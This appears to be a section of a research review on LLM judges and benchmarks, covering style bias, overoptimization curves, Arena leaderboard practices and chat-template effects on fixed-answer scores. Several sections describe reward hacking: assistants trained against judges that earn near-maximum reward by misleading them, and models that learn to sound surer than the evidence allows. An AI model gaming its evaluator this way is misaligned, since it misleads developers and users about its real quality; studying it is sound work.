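The losses are relative to the original score. The model scored about 41 on the DPO comparison, so its new scores would be roughly 38, 36, 15 and 2. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are harsh on unconventional style and lenient on major errors. They think this is backwards, because sarcasm makes an assistant slightly less helpful while a false answer makes it dishonest. Wu and Aji reported a similar preference in human raters in 2023.

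However, the alterations differ in size as well as in kind. In the paper's example, a user asks for a chatbot that can answer questions from CSV and PDF files, and the model's original answer lists 24 points. One point recommends putting the PDF data into the same format as the CSV data to make searching easier. The wrong version changes only that point, which now recommends inconsistent formatting to make searching easier. The new sentence contradicts itself, so a reader might take it for a slip. The sarcastic version adds a jeer to each of the 24 points.

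A difference in dose could account for the whole gap between the two results. As a rough calculation, suppose each false point removes 13% of the remaining score. Reversing all 24 points would then leave $0.87^{24} = 3.5\%$ of the score, a loss of 96%, the same as for sarcasm. Nobody has run that experiment, and other answers have more or fewer points.

The original answer also contains a mistake that is probably worse than the added one. The user asked for a "dqa chatbot", most likely meaning document question answering, but the model read it as data quality assurance. The wrong version keeps that mistake, so the judge was comparing a flawed answer with a slightly more flawed one.

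The style versions also lost some of the content. The sarcastic answer no longer explains what each PDF tool is for or names any software in the first step of its plan. The concise answer drops examples of extra processing and of errors to prepare for. The instructions for the concise version told GPT-4o-mini to cut "helpful tips", which a user may want, and comments in code, which matter because most of the prompts are technical. Some of the 63% and 96% is therefore a penalty for missing information.

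The judge's instructions also explain part of the result. They call for a friendly tone, so marking down sarcasm follows the instructions, although a 96% loss is far more than they require. The short versions lost most of their score even though, according to the instructions, short answers typically do better on both correctness and conciseness. This is better evidence of an unstated preference. The bland versions broke the rule about varied vocabulary and lost only 8%, though the rewriting in the chatbot example was very light ("fantastic idea" became "great idea").

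Another test in the same paper suggests that judges don't reward every superficial sign of quality. Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers to make them look more authoritative. In one version they appended a list suited to the general topic, and in another they spread five to seven references through each answer, chosen to fit GPT-4's answer to the same question. Scores fell by about half in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini often called the references unnecessary.

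The wrong answers show that a false statement did little to hurt an otherwise good answer in the judge's comparison. That is a weakness in a benchmark, because one wrong drug dose can outweigh everything else in an answer. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the judge overlooked the errors or noticed them and still preferred the answer.

### How well the criteria explain single verdicts

A year later the same lead author analysed the verdicts one by one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used the same benchmark and the same five criteria. They also asked the judge to consider, before its overall verdict, how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. They then measured how well the criterion ratings predict the overall verdict:

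$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i-\hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i-\bar{o})^2}$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, on a scale from 1 to 5, $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict, and $\hat{o}_i$ is the prediction. In the linear version, the prediction is the best-fitting weighted sum of the five ratings. A more flexible version adds the square of each rating and the product of each pair. An $R^2$ of 1 means the ratings predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means they do no better than always guessing the average.

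| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Flexible $R^2$ | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 87% to 90% |
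| Final model rankings | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini's five ratings, including style, together explain 74% of the variance in its verdicts, so its style ratings alone can't explain more than that. If style alone decided the verdicts, the style ratings would predict them almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four judges in the 2024 study, where style and the overall score correlated at 0.999.

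Both results can be true because the 2024 figure compares averages. Suppose that a model's style rating and its overall verdict in one comparison both equal the model's general quality plus separate random errors, and that each error has $k$ times the variance of quality across models. In single comparisons, the rating and the verdict correlate at $1/(1+k)$. After averaging $n$ comparisons per model, they correlate at

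$$r_n = \frac{1}{1+k/n}$$

With $k = 9$, the correlation between the rating and the verdict is 0.10 for single comparisons, so the rating explains 1% of the variance in verdicts. The correlation rises to 0.99 when verdicts are averaged over the benchmark's 1,000 judgments per model. Almost any criterion related to general quality will therefore appear to determine the final score.

This also bears on the near-perfect fit in the last row of the table, which Feuer and colleagues attribute to the Bradley-Terry step that turns verdicts into a ranking. That step forces the models into one consistent order even if the underlying preferences are circular, which they argue hides how uncertain the ranking is. This may be part of the reason, but averaging would produce much the same effect without that step. The perfect 1.000 has a simpler explanation if the calculation used one row of data per model.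 The flexible version has 21 adjustable numbers and their first set contains only 12 models, so it would fit any scores exactly. The linear version has six adjustable numbers and would average an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on random scores, so its 0.998 does reflect a real relationship.

The unexplained variance is not necessarily random. The judge was instructed to change the weights from task to task, for example by counting correctness more for a medical question than for a poem, so a single formula with fixed weights would miss some of the variance even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly.

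Unreadable replies are another possible cause. When the software could not find a rating in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened with 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings in the tests without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. These ties probably made DeepSeek look less coherent than it was. They cannot explain QwQ's result, though, because about 60% of QwQ's variance was unexplained even in a test where fewer than 1% of its ratings were missing.

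The ratings also failed to separate the five criteria. In the first set of models, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93. When the judge rated one criterion at a time in separate runs, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models stayed largely the same. So the high correlations do not come only from having the judge rate all five criteria in one reply.

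This weakens the case that style drives the verdicts. If a judge's ratings for style and correctness are nearly interchangeable, a correlation of 0.999 for one and 0.881 for the other is weak evidence of which one influences its verdicts more. The order of the criteria could also explain part of the difference, because style comes last and the judge therefore writes its style rating nearest to its overall verdict.

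### Small edits of similar size

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison of style and substance because it tests one small edit at a time. Seven judges rated whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's form. Others changed its scope (for instance, from one river basin to all basins) or its certainty (for instance, by dropping "may").

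Three people first read all 478 pairs of claims without knowing which claim in each pair had been edited. The researchers kept only the edits that most of these readers understood as intended. They also converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts themselves, so that they could compare all judges at a point where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same when the form changed.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
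|---|---|
| **Form only** | |
| Layout | 3% |
| Formal or informal wording | 5% |
| Order of clauses | 8% |
| **What the claim covers** | |
| A wider population | 30% |
| One observation restated as a general property | 36% |
| Another field of application | 45% |
| A stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | 45% |
| **How firmly it commits** | |
| A hedge removed | 21% |
| An intensifier added | 24% |
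| A limiting condition removed | 38% |

On average, small edits to style changed 5.5% of verdicts, and small edits to content changed 32%. Content edits were therefore about six times as likely to change the verdict, which is the opposite of what the losses of 13% and 96% suggest. But the judges still missed about two-thirds of the content edits, which makes it more likely that the judge in the altered-answers experiment failed to detect many of the wrong facts, rather than detecting them and not penalizing them.

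The judges were worst at noticing when a claim had become more confident. All seven were less sensitive to firmness than to coverage, by 12 percentage points on average. A model could therefore learn to sound surer than its evidence allows, and these judges would often not mark it down.

The comparison is limited because an overstated claim is not the same as a false one, and the edits of form were mild, with nothing like the jeering in the sarcastic answers. The experiment also cannot show whether judges prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues had to drop both kinds of edit that added words, because their readers could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias toward wordiness below 0.011 in all the judges it covers, though with only one set of instructions.

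### Fixed content and newer judges

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied larger style changes to whole research ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, starts from 600 papers at two leading machine learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each idea. Some versions changed only the presentation, making the text wordier, grander, more confident or more insistent on the idea's novelty. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few changed both, such as by presenting an idea with little substance in visionary language.

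Judges rated each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. They did so once with no background reading, once with papers from the same field and once with papers chosen for the particular idea. Ji and colleagues report three measures:

- The style bias index is the average change in rating when only the style changes.
- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better content gets the higher score.
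- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language.

The formula for the style bias index subtracts the rating of a plain version twice, and the two terms cancel. What remains is

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|J(\text{styled version}) - J(\text{paraphrase})\bigr|$$

where $J$ is the judge's rating. Because of the absolute value, the index does not show whether a style helped or hurt. It also counts random variation, so an inconsistent judge would seem biased even if it had no taste in style at all. These are the averages over the three kinds of background.

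| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |

Newer judges do better than Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that almost never scored the better idea higher. Excluding it would raise Ji and colleagues' headline averages from 50% to 62% for substance recognition and from 55% to 70% for the adversarial win rate.

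Among the newer judges, however, size did not help. Qwen3.5-27B changed its ratings less than half as much as Qwen3.5-4B when the style changed, but it was much worse at recognizing better content. One possible reason is that the larger model gives tied scores more often. The measures count a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives ties can score below 50% without ever rating the worse idea higher.

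A judge can appear unbiased because it hardly distinguishes between ideas. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, had a style bias index of 0.08 when it read papers from the same field, but it did not score the better idea higher in any pair. Background reading did not reliably help the other judges either. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read papers chosen for each idea, its substance recognition fell from 76% to 40%.

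The percentages are less precise than the paper suggests. Its reported standard errors match $p(1-p)/100$, which is the variance of a proportion $p$ from 100 pairs, but the standard error is the square root of that variance. A rate of 86% with one kind of background is therefore accurate to about seven points either way, and a rate near 50% to about ten. The gap between the two Qwen models is still too large to be due to chance.

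Some of the style effect is legitimate, since the largest shift, 1.19, was in ratings for clarity, which depends partly on wording. Some rewrites also changed more than the style. Human experts checked 240 pairs that were meant to have the same content and found that 92.5% did, and they rated the two versions as equally good in 89.7% of cases. The figure was lowest, 82.5%, for versions that combined grand language, claims of novelty and talk of applications. Even so, the effect was large enough to influence decisions. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, style changes replaced an average of 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

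Asking the judge to watch out for style had mixed results. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's substance recognition from 46% to 73%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 80% to 75% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 62% to 55%. Ji and colleagues got better results by training a small model to describe the style of each idea and give the judge a note on what to disregard. Across the four judges in the table, this raised substance recognition from 50% to 76% and the adversarial win rate from 55% to 90%. But the style bias index fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so the judges' ratings still moved almost as much with style as before. The small model was trained on 2,000 examples, apparently of the same kinds of rewriting as those in the test, so it may do less well with styles it has not seen.

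Ji and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models, and research ideas are harder to judge than most requests to an assistant. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a 2026 toolkit for testing judges, covers other subjects, including safety, persuasion and misuse. Its first experiments tested four judges on four benchmarks. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes in formatting, phrasing or length alone sometimes caused errors.

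## What happens when a model is trained for the judge's approval?

When developers train a model for a judge's approval, the judge's score usually keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure rises at first and then stalls or falls. This happens because training reinforces any answer that scores highly, including answers the judge overrates. The judge's errors do limited harm when it compares models that were not trained on its scores, because those models' answers benefit from the errors only occasionally, by chance.

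Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from the mildest case. Suppose the score of an answer is its true quality $q$ plus an independent random error $e$, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}\, s$$

If quality and error vary equally, the score correlates with quality at 0.71, and an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better, with the other point due to error. Higher-scoring answers are therefore still better on average. For quality to fall as the score rises, the relation between the two has to break down for unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model learns to reward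 length, and optimization can then make answers longer than is useful.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized an assistant to score well on a proxy while tracking its gold score.

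They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

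$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The table shows the curves for invented values, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for the gold score and $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$ for the proxy.

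| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 0.66 |

As the number of answers increases from 148 to 60,000, the proxy score rises by half while the gold score falls by a third. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is good because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

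One of their real examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on a single question therefore don't necessarily follow the smooth average curve. The gold model also scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge", the correct answer, so its score is not ground truth either.

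Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped only in the way that stopping training early would.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best attainable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

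$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\ln(pM)$, further optimization cannot add quality, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are better. The rule fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very well. It also implies that data is an expensive remedy. With $p$ set to 1, going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 49%.

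### Training against an LLM judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with LLM judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained judges to copy its scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of the judges that reasoned had learned to do so by imitating gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then trained three small assistants by reinforcement learning, with the judges' scores as the reward.

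Non-reasoning judges of every size led to reward hacking. The assistants ended up with nearly the maximum reward from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge let gold scores peak higher and delayed their fall, but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

Assistants trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also did well on the gold score, which rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before this training would not have predicted the difference. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

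| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold score of the assistants it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from gold standard | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold standard | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold standard | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking, and one of the two successful judges had the lowest agreement of the five. Benchmark developers usually validate a judge by checking its agreement with people on a fixed set of answers, but this does not show how well the judge will score answers from a model trained against it or a similar judge.

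Liu and colleagues then tested the Llama-3.1-8B assistant on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also tested a version trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. They scored both with style control.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on pairwise verdicts | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on single scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
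| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

An eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 therefore roughly matched o3, one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models of 2025. When Liu and colleagues inspected the answers, they found that both Llama models had earned their scores by misleading the judge. The rising gold score didn't indicate quality either, because the answers also misled gpt-oss-120b, even after the team rewrote its instructions to guard against the problem. Gao and colleagues had listed deliberate manipulation of the measure as a possible cause of overoptimization, but thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do it.

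The ranking depends on style control. Without it, the model trained on single scores falls below Gemini 2.5 in creative writing (85.6 against 88.8), while the one trained on pairwise verdicts rises to 99.2 in that category and 97.2 on hard prompts. The result also depended on the starting model, since the two Qwen assistants scored lower on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues report no fixed-answer scores, and their gold standard was itself a judge, so their experiment shows that a judge-scored benchmark can fail badly but not whether the models lost knowledge or accuracy.

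### The same training with an answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compares the judge's approval with actual correctness on GSM8K math problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the answer key, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

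The gap between the two depends on how often the model is wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.21, $f$ was 0.65 and $m$ was 0.04, which gives a gap of 0.51. The judge's scores were already far too high, and training raised the gap to 0.74, close to the maximum of about 0.8.

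Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a format that left no room for intermediate steps. When the models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and after training the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. A model that is usually right has few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The danger is greater on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where people also find the answers hardest to check.

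A control run used the same data and method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points and the gap barely changed, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation.

Testing with a different judge from the one used in training offered only limited protection. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. Training with this stricter judge as the reward prevented the score inflation.

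Training for approval can also produce real gains before it goes wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Its accuracy on reasoning problems rose strongly and then collapsed, while the reward continued to increase. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A developer who stopped training early would have had a better model, but would have needed some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

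### Ordinary preference tuning

Most preference tuning optimizes for a judge's approval much less strongly than these experiments did. In Feuer and colleagues' main test, DPO used about 60,000 pairs of answers, whereas a full run by Liu and colleagues scored more than a million. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so training cannot keep testing new answers on a judge until one scores well. The increases in Arena-Hard scores after DPO may therefore be partly real. If such a model is still on the rising part of the curve, its answers may have become more helpful in ways that a test of knowledge does not measure.

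DPO has a similar curve, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse. Here, a judge from outside the training process revealed overoptimization, but an outside judge can also miss it. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO run, the AlpacaEval win rate was still rising after GSM8K scores had peaked.

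Current reward models still have this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Guerreiro (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When a preference reward model provided the only reward, the scores it gave kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. To counter this, Guerreiro had a language model periodically read the models' answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. This allowed longer training and gave better results on those benchmarks.

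A model can also improve on a judge-scored benchmark by training on similar questions, even if it never trains on a judge's verdicts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, an AI company, that differed only in how much of their supervised fine-tuning data came from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU |
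|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. The paper describes this as a sign of possible overfitting to the Arena. Another possibility is that the models became better at answering the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask, which would be a real but narrow improvement. The win rate and MMLU score are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

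### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case from a public leaderboard involved human voters, not a judge model. In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison quotes, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

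LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style control moved that version from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its lead over the released one. The drop of 30 places somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating.

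The released model did better on fixed-answer tests than with voters. The testing company Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an index of seven tests, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the voters' view, at only 13.8 for creative writing and 13.2 for hard prompts in Liu and colleagues' tables. Without fixed-answer scores for the experimental version, we can't tell whether tuning for votes reduced its accuracy. But two versions with the same name can differ greatly in their appeal to voters, so combining the experimental version's rating with the released version's test results would not describe any one model.

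Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama. Meta's head of generative AI had denied a separate allegation that the company trained on test sets.

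Choosing the highest-rated of many versions also optimizes for the judge's approval. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. To test the effect of luck, its researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10, so the highest-rated of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true rating on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that could reflect both luck and a real difference in appeal.

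LMArena replied to the study that this selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. That is true of the part due to luck, but new votes will keep favouring a version that voters really do prefer. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said that if private testing helps developers optimize for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defence of a leaderboard that measures preference rather than accuracy.

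The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer who wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Developers may still test several versions privately and release the one that voters like best.

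## How good a yardstick are fixed-answer benchmarks?

A sound answer key is better evidence of whether a particular answer is correct than a judge's preference is. Fixed-answer benchmarks are much weaker evidence of whether a model is honest, helpful or harmless, which is what SOS-Bench is meant to measure. Their scores can change with the format of a prompt or an answer, some of their questions and graders are faulty, and scores on many safety tests mostly reflect general ability.

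### The case for judges

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between benchmarks can't show whether to trust the fixed-answer or the judge-scored kind. Suppose HELM and Arena-Hard measure only one quality in common, which correlates at 0.95 with HELM and 0.42 with Arena-Hard. Their scores would then correlate at 0.40 (0.95 × 0.42), and swapping the two figures would give the same result. HELM's close agreement with LiveBench doesn't settle the question, because both could have the same gaps.

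Defenders of LLM judges can also argue that fixed-answer tests are the less sensitive measure. GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on open-ended requests about as often as those raters agreed with one another, while MMLU scores largely failed to reflect the difference that users noticed between chat-tuned and base models. On this view, a flat test score after preference tuning is weak evidence that the tuning failed to improve the model.

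Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neither Valid nor Reliable* that agreement with people validates a judge only if the human ratings measure the right thing. They looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a standard set of human ratings of summaries. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, another used a new one, and the third added irrelevant material to the original definition. The papers also changed the rating scale. A high correlation under these conditions doesn't show what the judge and the raters agree about.

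The two sides are partly answering different questions. A statement's truth doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so a judge that contradicts a sound answer key is wrong. But whether a model is honest or harmless is a broader question, and test scores and judges' verdicts are both only indicators of it.

### What SOS-Bench adds up

| Category | Questions | Share of total | Largest tests, as a share of the category |
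|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | 14.8% | MMLU-Pro 53%, BIG-Bench Hard 30% |
| Instruction following | 740 | 0.5% | IFEval 73%, LiveBench 27% |
| Safety | 129,090 | 84.7% | BBQ 45%, SALAD-Bench 24%, JailbreakHub 12% |
| Total | 152,380 | 100% | |

The imbalance between categories makes the instruction-following score imprecise, but safety doesn't outweigh the other two categories because Feuer and colleagues report the three scores separately. The imbalance within a category matters more, and its effect depends on how they combined the tests.

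They describe each score as an "average of normalized accuracies (by the size of the test set)". This could mean that every test counts equally, or that a test counts in proportion to its size. The margins of error offer a clue. If test $i$ has weight $w_i$, accuracy $p_i$ and $n_i$ questions, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

Weighting the tests by size gives the UltraChat model's safety score of 47.9 a margin of 0.27 points, exactly as the paper reports. Equal weights would give about 1.1 points, assuming similar accuracy on every test. Weighting by size is therefore more likely, though the score could be an equal average with a margin calculated from the total number of questions. Readers can check this using the individual test results in the project's public repository.

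Weighting the tests by size gives very different safety scores from weighting them equally. StrongREJECT has 310 questions that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. If tests are weighted by size, a model that went from failing every StrongREJECT question to passing every one would gain 0.24 points in safety, less than the margin of error. With equal weights, it would gain 8.3 points. Under size weighting, Magpie's five-point safety gain after DPO could come entirely from an 11-point gain on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes.

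The category labels raise separate problems. Feuer and colleagues concede that honesty involves more than world knowledge, but they define the more honest model as the one that scores higher on knowledge tests, even if the lower-scoring model admits what it doesn't know. On a four-option question, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the score rewards bluffing.

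Among the safety benchmarks, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is unusual. It consists of 3,670 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. SOS-Bench scores it by inverse accuracy, so every wrong answer counts as safe. A model that guesses at random among the four options scores 75, and one that gets worse at chemistry gets a higher safety score even as its knowledge score falls.

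In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) defend the inverted score on the grounds that it rewards developers for suppressing dangerous knowledge as models become more capable. That works if the rest of the model's knowledge stays intact. If accuracy fell only on WMDP, that would suggest the suppression had worked, but an equal fall on harmless chemistry and biology questions would point to a general loss of knowledge.

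WMDP can't explain much of the SOS-Bench results if the tests are weighted by size. A two-point drop in WMDP accuracy would raise the safety score by only 0.06 points. Even a drop from perfect accuracy to chance would add just 2.1 points, less than half of Magpie's increase.

### Lost knowledge or lost format?

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Developers use different templates, and a model trained with one may do badly with another. Feuer and colleagues tested the same models on the LiveBench questions, using three templates for each model.

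| Model and training data | Zephyr template | Hermes template | Base model's own template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraChat | 14.1 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 23.2 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 19.1 | 12.5 | 22.8 |

The wrong chat template lowered the Mistral model's score by 10.3 points, many times the one or two points lost in world knowledge after DPO. The weights were the same in every test, so the model had not lost any knowledge. With the Hermes template, the WildChat model's data analysis score fell from 33.3 to 3.3, while its mathematics and reasoning scores rose by three or four points. Feuer and colleagues warn that many exact-match benchmarks don't apply chat templates correctly.

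Recent papers show that format still affects benchmark scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying each model's own chat template lowered accuracy on all six models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a model that explained itself or repeated the list of options on 950 of 1,072 questions. The grading software took the first option letter it found, which was often the "A" at the top of the repeated list. The model scored 48 points below its peers, largely because it hadn't followed the answer format.

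A model that fails to follow the format does have a fault, and for software that expects a single letter it may be a serious one. But it is a different fault from ignorance, and it calls for a different repair. Several checks could separate the two:

- Researchers can compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option. If the right option is still the most probable but the written answers have got worse, the knowledge is still there.
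- They can read the failures. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, a 2026 study of coding models, sorted failed programs by cause. The share that were well-formed but did the wrong thing ranged from 0% to 100% across the combinations it examined.
- They can allow longer answers or a second attempt. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), many of Llama 2's failures were answers cut off before they reached the point. With a chat template and a higher length limit, Llama 3's accuracy was about 80% both with no documents in the prompt and with 14, and far more stable than under the shorter limit.

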